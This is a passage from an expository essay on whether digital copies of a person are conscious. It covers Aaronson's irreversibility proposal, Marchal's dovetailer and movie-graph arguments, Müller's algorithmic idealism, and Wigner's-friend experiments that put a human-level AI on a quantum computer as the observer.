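On this proposal, a standard digital copy of Dave would be unconscious, however well it talked, because the computer running it has a clean digital layer. The heat and electrical noise in its chips make no difference, since the computer is designed to keep them from affecting the program. The sliced water computer would have no headaches on either side of the sheet. A giant lookup table would feel nothing, and neither would a quantum computer that simulated Dave's thoughts and then perfectly reversed the simulation. A computer that ran a simulation three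 times to guard against errors would produce three experiences only if each run was tied to its own irreversible events. A machine built to amplify its own fluctuations in the right way might still be conscious, so the proposal doesn't restrict consciousness to living tissue.

Aaronson offers all of this tentatively. He describes the talk as entertainment, admits that he has no convincing independent argument for the idea, and says he is exploring it more because it deserves a hearing than because he believes it. Its main merit is that it would solve many puzzles. That is some reason to take it seriously, but a theory on which nothing was conscious would solve the same puzzles.

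Aaronson's proposal also has the odd consequence that one might have to wait billions of years to be certain that something was conscious today, because whether a process is irreversible can depend on the distant future. Members of his audience objected that if a reflecting boundary enclosed the solar system, every process inside would eventually reverse itself, and it seems that nobody there could be conscious. Aaronson replies that our universe appears to be expanding in a way that carries some records permanently out of reach. If this turned out to be false, he would abandon the proposal rather than conclude that nobody had ever been conscious.

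The moral consequences are hard to accept too. The proposal implies that it would be fine to torture a digital copy, even though the copy might beg for its life. Aaronson responds that harm means little if an operator can restore the victim from a backup or run the process in reverse. But this assumes that the copy felt nothing in the meantime. Even if a drug could erase every trace of Dave's pain from his brain, he would still have felt that pain.

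Unlike the other arguments, this one could be undermined by a successful scan. Suppose technicians copy Dave without harming him, and DigiDave predicts BioDave's behaviour very accurately, apart from small differences that they can trace to quantum chance. Then Dave's brain has a clean digital layer. BioDave is plainly conscious, so having such a layer can't prevent consciousness. The scan would therefore remove Aaronson's reason for thinking that DigiDave wasn't conscious, though it wouldn't show that he was.

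## Deriving testable physics from computationalism

Marchal accepts that copying a mind would have strange consequences, but he thinks some of them are predictions about physics. If people can survive as programs, he argues, the laws of physics must follow from facts about computation. Someone could then work out those laws on paper and compare them with the ones physicists have measured. Everyone could check the result, unlike what Dave finds when he opens his eyes, and nobody would have to scan him.

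Marchal (2004), in *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, starts from three assumptions, which he calls "comp" when taken together:

- There is a level of detail at which a doctor could replace your parts with digital ones that do the same job, and you would notice no change. Marchal calls this the substitution level.
- Every universal computer can imitate every other, given enough time. This is a version of Church's thesis.
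- Statements of arithmetic, such as that 1 + 1 = 2 or that a certain program eventually stops, are true or false whatever else exists.

The first assumption is stronger than computationalism, since it covers survival as well as consciousness. But it is very permissive about what the doctor has to replace, which might be your brain, your whole body or even the galaxy. It also allows that the brain could be a quantum computer, since an ordinary computer can simulate one, though slowly. Marchal thinks nobody could ever know the right level for the replacement, so a patient who says yes to the doctor is making a bet.

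### A program that runs every program

Marchal's argument has eight steps. In the first, a machine in Brussels scans Dave and destroys his body, and another rebuilds him in Helsinki. By assumption, he survives. In the second, the machine in Helsinki waits a year before rebuilding him. Dave cannot notice the wait, so his diary is the same as if he had arrived at once, but his sister's diary covers the extra year.

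The third step is the case of Washington and Moscow, where Dave cannot be certain which city he will see. In the fourth, the machine in Moscow waits a year while the one in Washington doesn't. Marchal argues that the delay should not change Dave's expectations, since neither successor can feel it. If he gave each city a probability of 1/2 before, he should still do so.

Next, the scanner in Brussels leaves Dave's body unharmed while a machine in Amsterdam builds a copy. Marchal treats this as a duplication in which the delay in Brussels is zero, so Dave should be as unsure about staying in Brussels as he was about going to Washington. Marchal admits this is counterintuitive. He points out that none of these trips could prove comp. If Dave was sure he would stay in Brussels, the man in Amsterdam will know that prediction was wrong, but will never convince the man who stayed.

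In the sixth step, a computer rebuilds Dave inside a simulated city. If the simulation is good enough, for a while he can't tell that the city isn't real, so Marchal again concludes that Dave's expectations should be the same.

The seventh step introduces the universal dovetailer, a program that runs every possible program. It alternates between programs because some never stop, and if it ran them one after another it would get stuck on the first of these. In round 1 it runs the first step of program 1. In round 2 it runs the second step of program 1 and the first step of program 2. In each later round it runs the next step of every program it has already started, then the first step of a new program. It reaches step 1,000 of program 500 in round 1,499.

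Listing only the programs that always give an answer can't avoid this, because no programming language can contain exactly those programs. Suppose one did, and call its programs P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Define a function g(n) = Pₙ(n) + 1. Since g is easy to compute, some program Pₖ on the list computes it. But then Pₖ(k) = Pₖ(k) + 1, which is impossible.

Suppose a physical computer runs the dovetailer forever. Its programs include simulations of Dave's brain in its present state, in every environment a computer can simulate. The dovetailer reaches this state infinitely many times and continues from it in infinitely many ways. If Dave is about to drop a pen, the pen falls in some continuations and turns into a bird in others. By the earlier steps, it doesn't matter to Dave when a continuation runs or whether it is a simulation, so he should expect to see the pen fall only if falling somehow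 dominates among his continuations. For Dave, physics would be the statistics of these continuations.

### The movie-graph argument

An obvious reply is that no such computer exists, perhaps because the universe is too small to run much of the dovetailer. The continuations that bother Marchal would then never happen. He calls this reply ad hoc but admits that it is logically possible at this stage. The eighth step, the movie-graph argument, tries to rule it out by showing that a conscious computation doesn't need a physical computer.

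Suppose a computer produces a dream of Dave's that has no input or output. Because the dream takes a fixed course, an engineer could record it and let the recording replace the working parts. In the version that gives the argument its name, the recording is a film. Marchal thinks the engineer could reduce the physical activity as far as she liked, even to nothing. The machine would then be right only by accident, since it would go wrong if anything in the dream had been different. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, who found a similar argument independently, showed how to fix this. The engineer adds spare machinery that would take over if anything changed, but it never moves during the actual dream because nothing changes.

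The repaired machine would respond correctly to every change, so computationalism seems to imply that it produces the dream. Yet almost nothing happens in it, and Marchal finds it absurd that so little physical activity could produce an experience. He concludes that the dream belongs to the abstract computation, whether or not anything runs it. Every step of every program corresponds to a truth of arithmetic, so arithmetic already contains the dovetailer's whole run, including Dave's continuations. Physical laws must then come from a probability measure over computations, a rule that assigns a weight to each set of possible histories.

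The argument's weak point is its claim that the result is absurd. The spare machinery stands still, but its arrangement determines what would have happened if the dream had gone differently. As with the sliced water computer, computationalists who already rely on such facts can say that a physical machine with the right structure produces the dream, even when most of that structure is idle. Maudlin drew a different conclusion than Marchal did and, according to Marchal, tried to modify computationalism to keep materialism.

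### Comparing arithmetic with quantum mechanics

Marchal proposes to derive the measure from arithmetic and compare it with quantum mechanics. If the two disagree, comp is false.

Marchal looks for the logic of the certainties, the statements to which the measure gives probability 1, rather than calculating the weights themselves. He does this by asking what an ideal machine could prove about its own continuations. He counts a statement p as certain when the machine can prove p *and* cannot prove not-p. He adds the second condition because a machine that contradicted itself could prove everything, including both p and not-p. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent machine of this kind cannot prove that it is consistent, so it cannot rule this out.

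He then limits p to statements that the dovetailer can reach, of the form "there is a number n such that P(n)", where a mechanical check settles P(n) for any given n. If such a statement is true, the machine can find the number and prove it. Write □p for "p is certain" and ◇p for "not-p is not certain". Marchal obtains the formula

p → □◇p.

In words, if p is true, then it is certain that p is not ruled out. The logician Robert Goldblatt showed in 1974 that a minimal form of quantum logic can be translated into a system with this formula as an axiom.

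Quantum logic differs from ordinary logic in how "and" combines with "or". In ordinary logic, "A and (B or C)" means the same as "(A and B) or (A and C)". Suppose an electron's spin is certain to be up if measured vertically. If measured horizontally, it is certain to be left or right, so "up and (left or right)" is true. But no state makes "up" and "left" both certain, or "up" and "right" both certain, so "(up and left) or (up and right)" is false. Marchal's arithmetic leads to a similar logic, which he regards as a partial confirmation of comp, though he stresses that it isn't a proof.

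### How much has Marchal derived?

The formula contains no time, energy or amplitudes, although Marchal calls it a "Little Abstract Schrödinger Equation". He hasn't derived the actual Schrödinger equation, which describes how quantum states change, or the rule that turns amplitudes into probabilities. Dave cannot use a logic of certainties to calculate that a mirror lets through one photon in ten.

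Even the match in logic is incomplete. Goldblatt's system has a rule that whatever it proves is also certain, and Marchal's may lack it. Marchal also tries three definitions of certainty, based on proof and consistency, proof and truth, or all three conditions, and each gives a different quantum-like logic. He had wrongly thought that one of these logics would collapse. He wrote that he didn't yet know whether having three would help or hinder people hoping to confirm or refute comp.

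The match is therefore weak evidence for computationalism. The theorems about what machines can prove are true whether or not computationalism is true, so only their resemblance to physics could support it. There are many quantum logics, and Marchal could choose among several definitions, so a chance resemblance wouldn't be very surprising.

A stronger test would use Bell's inequality, and Marchal lists this among his open problems. Suppose particles go out in pairs to two distant laboratories. Each laboratory chooses one of two settings, a or a′ in the first and b or b′ in the second, and gets a result of +1 or −1. Let E(a, b) be the average product of the two results. If the particles carried their answers with them, and neither laboratory's choice affected the other's result, then

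S = E(a, b) + E(a, b′) + E(a′, b) − E(a′, b′)

would have to lie between −2 and 2. Quantum mechanics allows values up to 2√2, or about 2.83, and experimenters have measured values above 2. If one of Marchal's logics implied that S never exceeds 2, experiments would already have refuted it. In 2004 he didn't know whether any of them did.

### Doubts about the measure

The argument also depends on steps that have nothing to do with quantum logic. Adlam would reject the Washington and Moscow step, because she thinks no probability of becoming one successor rather than the other is correct. If she is right, the later steps have no probability to preserve. Marchal can reply that people could share the evidence if the machines copied whole groups. If Dave and his sister go through together, each pair of successors will agree on how often they arrived in Washington and can settle their bets. That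 would answer the objection that such frequencies are always private. But every possible sequence of arrivals still occurs in some group, so the successors need a measure before they can dismiss the unusual ones.

Marchal also moves too quickly from the claim that Dave can't notice a delay to the claim that the delay makes no difference to what he should expect. If the machine in Moscow built nine men instead of one, none of them could notice this either, yet many people think Dave should then be more confident of seeing Moscow. So Marchal needs a further principle to explain why delays don't matter.

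The survival assumption is easier to drop. Someone who thinks each successor is a new person could ask which computation is producing their present experience, rather than which one they will become. Under Elga's principle, they would then divide their credence equally among all the computations that feel the same. This version avoids the question of identity, but it still relies on Elga's principle, which is disputed, and credence cannot be divided equally among infinitely many computations.

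Counting doesn't give a fixed proportion for an infinite collection, because the result depends on the order. If we list the whole numbers in their usual order, half of them are even. If we repeatedly list two odd numbers and then one even number (1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …), we still include every number, but only a third of the list is even. The same problem arises if we go through the continuations in the order the dovetailer runs them and count those in which the pen falls. A different schedule would give a different proportion, and on Marchal's own view the timing can't matter. He suggests putting the measure on complete, infinite histories. This requires deciding when two computations count as the same history, which he admits is hard, and he says elsewhere that nobody will ever define the measure precisely.

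The third assumption, that arithmetic is true independently of us, also doesn't by itself imply that any experiences exist. Even if it is eternally true that a program simulating Dave would reach the word "ouch" at a certain step, it doesn't follow that anybody is in pain. Marchal needs the movie-graph argument to get from the arithmetical truth to the experience, so a materialist who rejects that argument can accept all of arithmetic and still say that only physical computers produce experiences.

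### Müller's rule for what comes next

The physicist Markus Müller, who devised the case of Freya and Wigner with Jones, begins with the missing measure. In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2025) imagines a dying patient in 2048 who has paid a company to scan him and run him in a simulated world. The patient asks his doctor whether he will really wake up there. The doctor laughs and says this isn't a question, because the only facts are that there is a man now and there will be a computer later. Müller thinks it absurd that nothing can be said about what the patient should expect, and he proposes a law to fill the gap.

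The law has two parts. The first is that a "self state" contains everything relevant about an observer at a given moment. A self state is an abstract pattern, such as the pattern of connections in a brain, and can be written as a string of bits. Most self states don't describe anything we would call an observer. If BioDave and DigiDave are in exactly the same self state before they open their eyes, Müller holds that Dave is the pattern they both represent, so there is no further fact about which one he is.

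The second part is that a universal method of induction, applied to the present self state, gives the chance of each possible next one. Induction means extending past regularities into the future. We normally use it to guess what the world will do. Müller makes it a law of nature that determines what happens to you, and he doesn't assume that there is an external world.

### Algorithmic probability

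The simplest method he considers is based on algorithmic probability, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Imagine feeding a universal computer a program chosen by tossing a coin for each bit. The probability of picking a particular program p of length ℓ(p) is 2^(−ℓ(p)), so the probability that the computer prints the string x is

m(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum includes every program that prints x. A string of a million zeros has a short program, since the instruction "print a million zeros" takes few bits. A typical string of a million random bits has no program much shorter than itself, so its probability is around 2^(−1,000,000).

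To predict the next bit, we compare the programs that agree with the bits so far. Suppose Dave has seen 0101, and only two programs begin that way. One is 3 bits long and repeats 01 forever. The other is 8 bits long and prints 0101 followed by ones. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/256, so the probability that the next bit is 0 is

(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/256) = 32/33,

or about 97%. The method favours the simpler pattern without excluding the other.

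A real universal computer has infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can calculate the exact probabilities. The probabilities also depend on the choice of computer, because another machine might have a shorter program for the second pattern than for the first. Müller counts only results that hold for every universal computer as predictions of his theory. These predictions don't depend on an arbitrary choice of computer, but the theory may make no definite prediction about a short string like 0101.

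If a computable process generates the bits, then with probability 1 the predictions of Solomonoff's method approach that process's true probabilities as more bits arrive. Müller uses this to show that his law would agree with ordinary physics for an observer who has recorded a lot of data, if physics is computable in the right sense.

He also has a result in the other direction. Let μ be a set of computable probabilistic laws, and let K(μ) be the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies them. An observer who starts with no data and follows Müller's law has a probability of at least 2^(−K(μ)) of ending up with experiences that follow μ. So it will look to the observer as if there were an external world, most likely one with simple laws. This fits what we see, but we already knew that our world has fairly simple laws, and most other theories assume them.

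Müller has proved these results for what he calls the bit model, in which each moment adds one bit to the self state and nothing disappears, so an observer can never forget anything. He regards this as unrealistic. In a set of slides also called *Algorithmic idealism*, he lists a successor, the Parfit graph model, as due to appear in 2026 or 2027.

### What happens to simulated minds

On this theory, the chances of what Dave experiences next don't depend on the number of copies, because running 99 identical programs, or a million, leaves his self state the same. SSA and SIA both count observers, and Müller rejects such counting in general. He applies this to Boltzmann brains, which form from random motions of matter, complete with false memories. He argues that even if these vastly outnumbered ordinary brains, your next experience would almost certainly be an ordinary one, because that is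 what induction from your memories predicts.

For the same reason, he denies that if most minds are simulated, you are probably in a simulation. If a simulation runs without interference, he sees no difference between living in it and living in the world it simulates. He does predict that you won't see the Moon vanish and a laughing face announce that it created you. Ordinary physics predicts the same, so not seeing this doesn't favor his theory.

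Müller also thinks that starting a simulation lets us share a world with a mind but doesn't create that mind, since its self state exists as a mathematical pattern anyway. Nor, in his view, does switching off a closed simulation end its inhabitants' experiences, because their self states will go on changing according to the same law. He compares such a simulation to a movie rather than a zoo. If he is right, deleting DigiDave might not harm DigiDave, but we would want much better evidence for the theory before relying on that.

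Müller advises the dying patient to "be hopeful". The patient might experience the simulated world, though a complicated paradise designed for him is less likely than a place with simple laws. If the simulated world exists mathematically, he may not have needed to pay the company. Müller gives no probabilities, because that would take a better model and knowledge of the patient's self state, so he also has no figure yet for Dave's chance of waking up in the computer.

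### Probabilistic zombies

The strangest prediction concerns other people. Suppose a computer on your desk simulates a simple world in which a woman called Charlie lives. Let x be her self state and y a possible next state. There are now two probabilities to compare:

- P₃(y | x) is the probability that the figure on your screen goes from x to y, according to the rules of the simulation and anything you do to it.
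- P₁(y | x) is the probability that someone in self state x will next be in state y, according to Müller's law.

They are usually almost equal. Charlie's brain contains enough information about her world to infer its laws by induction and predict what the simulation will do. When you see her watch the sunrise, someone in her state really is likely to see one.

Then you place a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit beside her house. The figure on the screen is now almost certain to see a rabbit. But you haven't changed x, and nothing in Charlie's past suggests a rabbit, so an ordinary day still has a high probability under P₁. Müller concludes that the Charlie you knew will probably continue in a world without the rabbit. The figure on the screen now represents a much less likely successor, who remembers Charlie's life but sees the rabbit.

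In *Law without law*, Müller (2017) called such figures "probabilistic zombies". The name is misleading, because he sees no reason to think they are unconscious if Charlie was conscious. He has since renamed them "probabilistic changelings", after the folklore creatures that replace a stolen child. They can arise when an observer's self state is too simple for induction to recover the laws that govern the figure representing it.

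Nobody watching the screen could test this, because the program would make the figure scream at the rabbit whichever theory was true. Charlie might not be able to test it either. Seeing a rabbit should count against Müller's theory, which makes a rabbit much less likely for her than the view that she simply is the figure on the screen. But she would need to know beforehand that someone might tamper with her world. That knowledge would be part of her self state, so induction might then predict the rabbit too.

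### What failure would refute

Müller also wants his theory to be publicly testable. A successful version should predict genuinely quantum results, in particular violations of Bell's inequality that neither laboratory can use to send a message. He thinks it would be a mistake to build the quantum formalism into the theory, because its success would then show nothing. He also warns that finding mathematical elements that resemble those of quantum theory isn't enough, because the statistics of experiments are what matter. He doesn't name Marchal, but Marchal's formula isn't yet a success by this standard.

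Müller's own work doesn't meet the standard so far either. *Law without law* claims in its abstract that the theory predicts Bell violations. In his later paper, Müller more cautiously calls this a potential explanation that needs more work. He has sketched it for models that allow forgetting, but his proofs are for the bit model, which doesn't allow forgetting.

If either programme failed, computationalism might still be true. To reach physics, Marchal adds several assumptions to it. Suppose Dave's sister has a credence of 0.9 in computationalism. She also has a credence of 0.5 in each of four additions: that people survive copying, that computations need no hardware, that there is a correct measure, and that Marchal has described its certainties correctly. If she treats the five as independent, her credence that all of them are true is 0.9 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.056. Now suppose somebody shows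 that together they contradict an experiment, and she learns only that at least one is false. Her credence in computationalism becomes

(0.9 − 0.056) / (1 − 0.056) ≈ 0.894.

So a decisive refutation of comp would hardly change her mind about computationalism. Only someone already certain of the other four would have to abandon computationalism.

Müller would treat a failure as evidence first against a particular model. He describes algorithmic idealism as a framework that many models could fit, and compares it to the idea of curved space. The astronomer Zöllner proposed in 1872 that space is curved, but it took several decades and new experiments before Einstein found the right theory. Good ideas do sometimes develop this way, but it also means that no single failure would refute the framework. If every plausible model failed, the natural conclusion would be that induction isn't a law of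 nature, and a computationalist never had to believe that it was.

Discovering that physics isn't computable would do more damage. If no algorithm could calculate the probabilities of some experiment's results, Müller's guarantee of agreement with physics would no longer hold. If the brain depended on such a process, that would undermine Marchal's argument, because no digital substitute could do the brain's job. Even so, neither this discovery nor the failure of every scan of Dave would refute computationalism in the narrow sense.

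Even if Müller derived quantum statistics from his law, that wouldn't show whether digital minds are conscious. He says his theory doesn't apply to the felt qualities of experience or to why anything is conscious. It concerns only observations that someone could put into words, and he assumes from the start that a finite description captures everything about a person that matters. Marchal does try to include sensations, which he identifies with truths about a machine's observations that the machine cannot prove or communicate. But which truths a machine cannot prove depends only on how it reasons, so an unconscious copy of Dave that reasoned exactly as he does would be unable to prove the same ones.

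## Digital observers in quantum experiments

Marchal and Müller try to derive physics from a theory about minds. Some physicists have instead proposed putting a digital mind inside a physics experiment. Two people far apart would write down lists of results, and anyone could compare the lists afterwards.

### Wigner's friend

In 1961, the physicist Eugene Wigner imagined a friend in a sealed laboratory, watching a quantum system that may or may not produce a flash of light. If Wigner, outside, applies quantum mechanics to the whole laboratory, including the friend, the theory describes a superposition of a friend who saw a flash and a friend who saw nothing. Wigner thought his friend would already know whether there had been a flash, and he suspected that quantum mechanics might need changing where observers are involved.

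The physicist David Deutsch later added that the friend could pass Wigner a note reading "I have seen a definite outcome". The note would be the same whatever the friend saw, so it would not disturb the superposition. Wigner would then have a report of a definite outcome, even though his best theory would still describe the friend as not having seen one.

The superposition makes a practical difference if Wigner can reverse everything that happened in the laboratory, leaving the system as it was before anybody looked. He can't do this with a human friend, whose breath and body heat constantly carry information away. But the operator of a quantum computer can run its steps backwards, provided no information leaks out. *A "thoughtful" Local Friendliness no-go theorem* (Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel, 2023) therefore proposes a friend who is a human-level AI running on a very large quantum computer.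 DigiDave would qualify if his program ran on such a machine.

### Asking the AI or reversing it

The simplest version involves the AI, an experimenter called Alice who controls its computer, and a second experimenter, Bob, who is a long way off. Each run has four steps:

1. A source prepares two quantum bits in the entangled state (|0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|1⟩)/√2. One goes to the AI and the other to Bob.
2. The AI measures its bit and has the thought "I saw 0" or "I saw 1".
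3. Alice chooses at random between two options. She can ask the AI what it saw and write down its answer as her own result. Or she can run the whole computation backwards, until the AI has no trace of having looked, and then measure the bit herself at a different angle.
4. Bob chooses at random between two angles and measures his bit.

According to quantum mechanics, the AI's observation in step 2 turns the state of the two bits and the AI into

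(|0⟩|saw 0⟩|0⟩ + |1⟩|saw 1⟩|1⟩)/√2,

and Alice's reversal turns it back.

Alice and Bob are in effect playing a game. If Alice asks the AI and Bob uses his second angle, they win when their results match. In the other three combinations, they win when their results differ. If the AI saw one definite thing in every run, and Alice's and Bob's choices had no influence on what it saw or on each other's results, they could win at most 75% of the time. Quantum mechanics predicts that with the right angles they will win about 85% of the time.

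In the notation of Bell's inequality, with E again the average product of the two results, the 75% limit means that

S = −E(ask, 1) + E(ask, 2) − E(reverse, 1) − E(reverse, 2)

is at most 2, while quantum mechanics again allows about 2.83.

To see where the limit comes from, suppose each run has four definite values. A₁ is what the AI saw, A₂ is what Alice would get by reversing it, and B₁ and B₂ are what Bob would get at each angle. The run then contributes

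A₁(B₂ − B₁) − A₂(B₁ + B₂).

Bob's two values are either equal, which makes the first bracket zero, or opposite, which makes the second zero. The other bracket is 2 or −2, so no run contributes more than 2.

Experiments have already violated Bell's inequality, and physicists can respond by denying that unperformed measurements have results, which leaves no four values to put in the formula. That reply is not enough here, because the AI did make its measurement. Once A₁ is definite, the limit follows without assuming that the other three values exist in advance. In the runs where the AI saw 0, Alice gets the same answer whenever she asks, so only her other measurement can vary. With one varying measurement on her side and two on Bob's, preset values can always reproduce the correlations, as long as no signal passes between the two sides. The same is true of the runs where the AI saw 1.

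The limit is therefore numerically the same as Bell's when there are two options each. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) notes that with three options each, some results break Bell's limit but not this one, because this argument rests on weaker assumptions than Bell's.

### Six assumptions

Wiseman and colleagues list four metaphysical assumptions that together imply the limit:

- **Local Agency.** A random choice is uncorrelated with relevant events that no influence from it, travelling at the speed of light or slower, could reach.
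- **Physical Supervenience.** Every thought depends on a physical process in a brain or computer, so it happens in a limited region of space and time.
- **Ego Absolutism.** My communicable thoughts are real without qualification, and not just real in one branch or relative to one observer.
- **Friendliness.** If an independent party shows in open-ended conversation that it is at least as intelligent as I am, it has thoughts, and those it communicates are as real as mine.

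The experiment is possible if a digital computer can run a human-level AI and engineers can build extremely large and fast quantum computers.

Suppose the AI passes the conversation test. Friendliness and Ego Absolutism then imply that its thought "I saw 0" is an absolute fact. By Physical Supervenience, the thought occurs inside the computer, before Alice chooses. By Local Agency, neither Alice's choice nor Bob's can affect it, and neither choice can affect the other person's result. These conditions are enough to prove the 75% limit. So if quantum mechanics is right about the experiment, at least one of the six assumptions is false. If Alice and Bob carry out the experiment and win 85% of the time, the two technological assumptions are evidently true, so at least one of the other four must be false.

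### What would a violation say about the AI?

Rejecting any one of the four assumptions removes the contradiction. Someone who thinks computers cannot be conscious might welcome this result and reject Friendliness. On their view, nobody was in the laboratory to see anything, so A₁ was only a number in a memory register, and Alice and Bob performed an ordinary Bell experiment with an unusually large machine. Many-worlds theorists already reject Ego Absolutism, because they hold that the AI saw 0 in one branch and 1 in another. Local Agency fails in Bohmian mechanics, where particles always have definite positions, because a choice in one place can instantly affect particles elsewhere.

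Quantum mechanics also predicts 85% whether or not the AI is conscious. For someone who trusts the theory, the likelihood ratio between a conscious and an unconscious AI is therefore 1. Deutsch's note wouldn't help, for the same reason that DigiDave's testimony doesn't.

Rejecting Friendliness would not resolve the puzzle for long, either. If quantum mechanics applies to everything, a far more skilled experimenter could in principle perform the same experiment on a human friend. Nobody could then resolve the contradiction by denying that the friend had experiences, so we would have to reject one of the other assumptions. Once we had rejected it, the contradiction would give us no reason to deny that the AI has thoughts.

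Aaronson suggests that consciousness needs irreversible records. If so, the AI would feel nothing in the runs that Alice reverses, which is a more principled reason to treat it differently. But in the runs where she asks the AI for its result, a record does escape. Whether the AI was conscious of its result could then depend on a choice that Alice made later.

The experiment could provide evidence about consciousness under one kind of theory. Suppose Dave's sister is certain that conscious observation destroys a superposition, as Wigner suspected, and that nothing else would spoil the experiment. If the AI is conscious, Alice's reversal should fail to restore the original state, and she and Bob should win at most 75% of the time, rather than the 85% expected if it is unconscious. A win rate of at most 75% would then be excellent evidence of consciousness that anyone could check.

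The machine might be faulty, or large superpositions might collapse for reasons unrelated to minds. She would want to run an equally large program that nobody thinks is conscious, such as a weather forecast, and see whether she could reverse it. Even then, the result would persuade only people who already gave her theory some credence.

### Kent's duplicated friend

In *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, Kent (2023) argues that the four metaphysical assumptions don't imply the limit after all, because the proof also assumes that there is only ever one friend. Suppose that when the AI measures its bit, it becomes two observers in the same laboratory. C₀ always sees 0 and C₁ always sees 1, so

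p(c₀ = 0, c₁ = 1) = 1,

whatever Alice and Bob choose. Each observer can truly say that its thoughts are absolutely real. If Alice asks, one of them answers and the other ceases to exist. If she reverses the computation, they become one again.

The proof needed a single value A₁ that was fixed before Alice asked. Now both values exist from the start, and nothing has to determine in advance which of the two observers will answer her. The assumptions then require only that Alice and Bob cannot use their choices to send messages to each other. Quantum mechanics meets this requirement, so its predictions for the experiment can be correct while all four assumptions are true.

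There is only one world here and Alice is never duplicated, so this is not the many-worlds interpretation. Kent thinks something similar could happen in theories that describe reality as a distribution of mass. Under such a theory, two overlapping friends might exist during the experiment, each with half the normal density. If consciousness depends on how a system processes information, it would be odd for halving the density to matter. But the same reasoning seems to apply to a friend with a billionth of the normal density, and these theories produce many such faint remnants. Kent suggests that a remnant might stop being conscious once it was too faint to stand out from the background.

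To close the gap, Kent proposes a further assumption, "unique continuation of personal identity", under which a conscious observer has at most one conscious successor at any later time and at most one conscious predecessor at any earlier time. He expects fewer people to accept this than accept the original four assumptions. Anyone who thinks that BioDave and DigiDave could both be conscious successors of Dave has to reject it as a general principle. They could still think that no duplication happens in Alice's laboratory, but they would need a reason.

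His other main objection is to the word "thoughts", which Wiseman and colleagues chose in order to avoid arguments about consciousness. But people also have unconscious thoughts, which can affect their behaviour without their noticing. Descartes could not doubt that he was thinking, but this supports Ego Absolutism only for *conscious* thoughts. An AI might match human intelligence using only unconscious thoughts, and then there would be no special reason to treat its "I saw 0" as more real than any other physical process. The AI might also lie about what it saw.

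Kent therefore rewrites Friendliness to say that a party who persuasively displays both intelligence and honesty has conscious thoughts as real as one's own. This makes the argument clearer, but a biological theorist would deny the new assumption. Kent himself doesn't accept it without a supporting theory of consciousness. Such a theory might imply that a human-level AI is more conscious than we are, less conscious, or not conscious at all, or that it loses consciousness only while it is in a superposition. He concludes that the experiment can't be truly persuasive until we have an evidence-based theory, although it might help us find one.

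### Freya in two rooms

Kent uses duplication to show how the assumptions could still hold despite a violation, while Jones and Müller argue from it that the assumptions were already doubtful without quantum mechanics. In their Thought Experiment 1, a machine copies Freya while she sleeps in a closed laboratory. One Freya wakes up in a blue room and the other in a green room, and each looks around. Both then go back to sleep, and the machine erases their memories of the rooms and merges them into one person, who wakes up near the exit.

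This Freya has good reason to think she is the person who arrived that morning. But she is as closely connected to the woman who saw blue as to the woman who saw green, and she remembers being neither. It is hard to say whether she was in the blue room, the green room or both without first choosing a theory of personal identity. According to Ego Absolutism, *my* thoughts are absolutely real, but before the experiment it is unclear whose thoughts that afternoon will count as Freya's. Jones and Müller conclude that one may already regard the assumption as violated.

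The mathematical version of their point is more persuasive. The proof of the 75% limit uses a single variable for what the friend saw. Classical physics has no such variable for what Freya will see, only one for each of her two successors. Their claim doesn't cover every possible theory, whereas the quantum argument would rule out such a variable in any theory that gives the right results and respects Local Agency.

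The two cases still differ, because the difficulty in Freya's case is about who saw something, while in the AI's case it may be about what was seen at all. If Dave's sister put a camera in each of Freya's rooms, she would know exactly what was seen in both, and the only open question would be which sight to call Freya's. If Alice put a camera inside the AI's computer and kept the recording, she could no longer reverse the observation. Jones and Müller accept that no classical copying could produce the 85%, but they claim that the most interesting philosophical consequence, the failure of absolute observations, doesn't depend on it.

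### Predictions that only one person can check

Jones and Müller call the feature these cases share "Restriction A". A theory is subject to it if, for some experiments, even a complete description within the theory does not give a joint probability distribution for what all the observers will see. Such a distribution would include a probability for each combination of observations, such as the AI seeing 0 while Alice gets +1 and Bob gets −1.

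For one observer, the restriction means that the theory gives her no prediction. Freya is in this position because classical physics gives her no probability of seeing blue. For two or more observers, each might get a prediction, but the predictions don't fit together. The AI is in this position if Local Agency holds. Quantum mechanics gives it equal probabilities of seeing 0 and 1 when it looks, but no single distribution covers what it, Alice and Bob see across all their choices. Freya and Wigner's disagreement about the coin was another example, because adding Elga's principle gave each of them a probability, but not the same one.

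An ordinary experiment cannot have this feature, because an outsider could record what everyone saw, repeat the experiment and work out the joint frequencies. A theory that failed to predict them would be incomplete. Restriction A can therefore hold only if something stops outsiders from collecting the results. In the AI's case, the sealed computer and the reversal stop them. In Freya's case, they can't collect the results because nobody outside can say which successor's experience counts as hers.

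Jones and Müller therefore distinguish predictions that people can check publicly from those that an observer can check only privately. They argue that physics has typically provided only the first kind. If Freya predicts that she will see blue, she can check by opening her eyes, but no one else can check for her.

The result of a private check like this may not last long. When Alice reverses a run, the AI forgets whether its prediction was right, just as the merged Freya forgets her room. Neither could build up a record over many runs unless some memory survived.

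They also define an observer as something you can imagine being, with a continuing stream of experience. This definition is enough for asking what an observer will see, but it assumes that the observer is conscious. If DigiDave is unconscious, he has no private check to make, and Restriction A doesn't apply to him.

The distinction matters in cosmology too. Some models of the universe contain far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary ones. Cosmologists often reject these models by arguing that you would then probably be a Boltzmann brain, and would soon see the familiar sky give way to random radiation. But physics gives only the number of copies of you that will see this. Converting that number into a probability that you will see it requires a rule such as Elga's, and Müller's rule of induction leads to the opposite conclusion. Jones and Müller argue that cosmologists can't reject such a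 model on this ground without choosing a rule.

### From a photon to a betting program

The first experiment to break the limit, in 2020, used the path of a single photon as the friend. Anyone who counts every suitable physical interaction as an observation can take that as a violation, subject to the usual loopholes in Bell experiments. Most people would say that a photon doesn't observe anything, so the result doesn't contradict the assumptions. Researchers call this the observer loophole, and they hope to narrow it by using more sophisticated friends.

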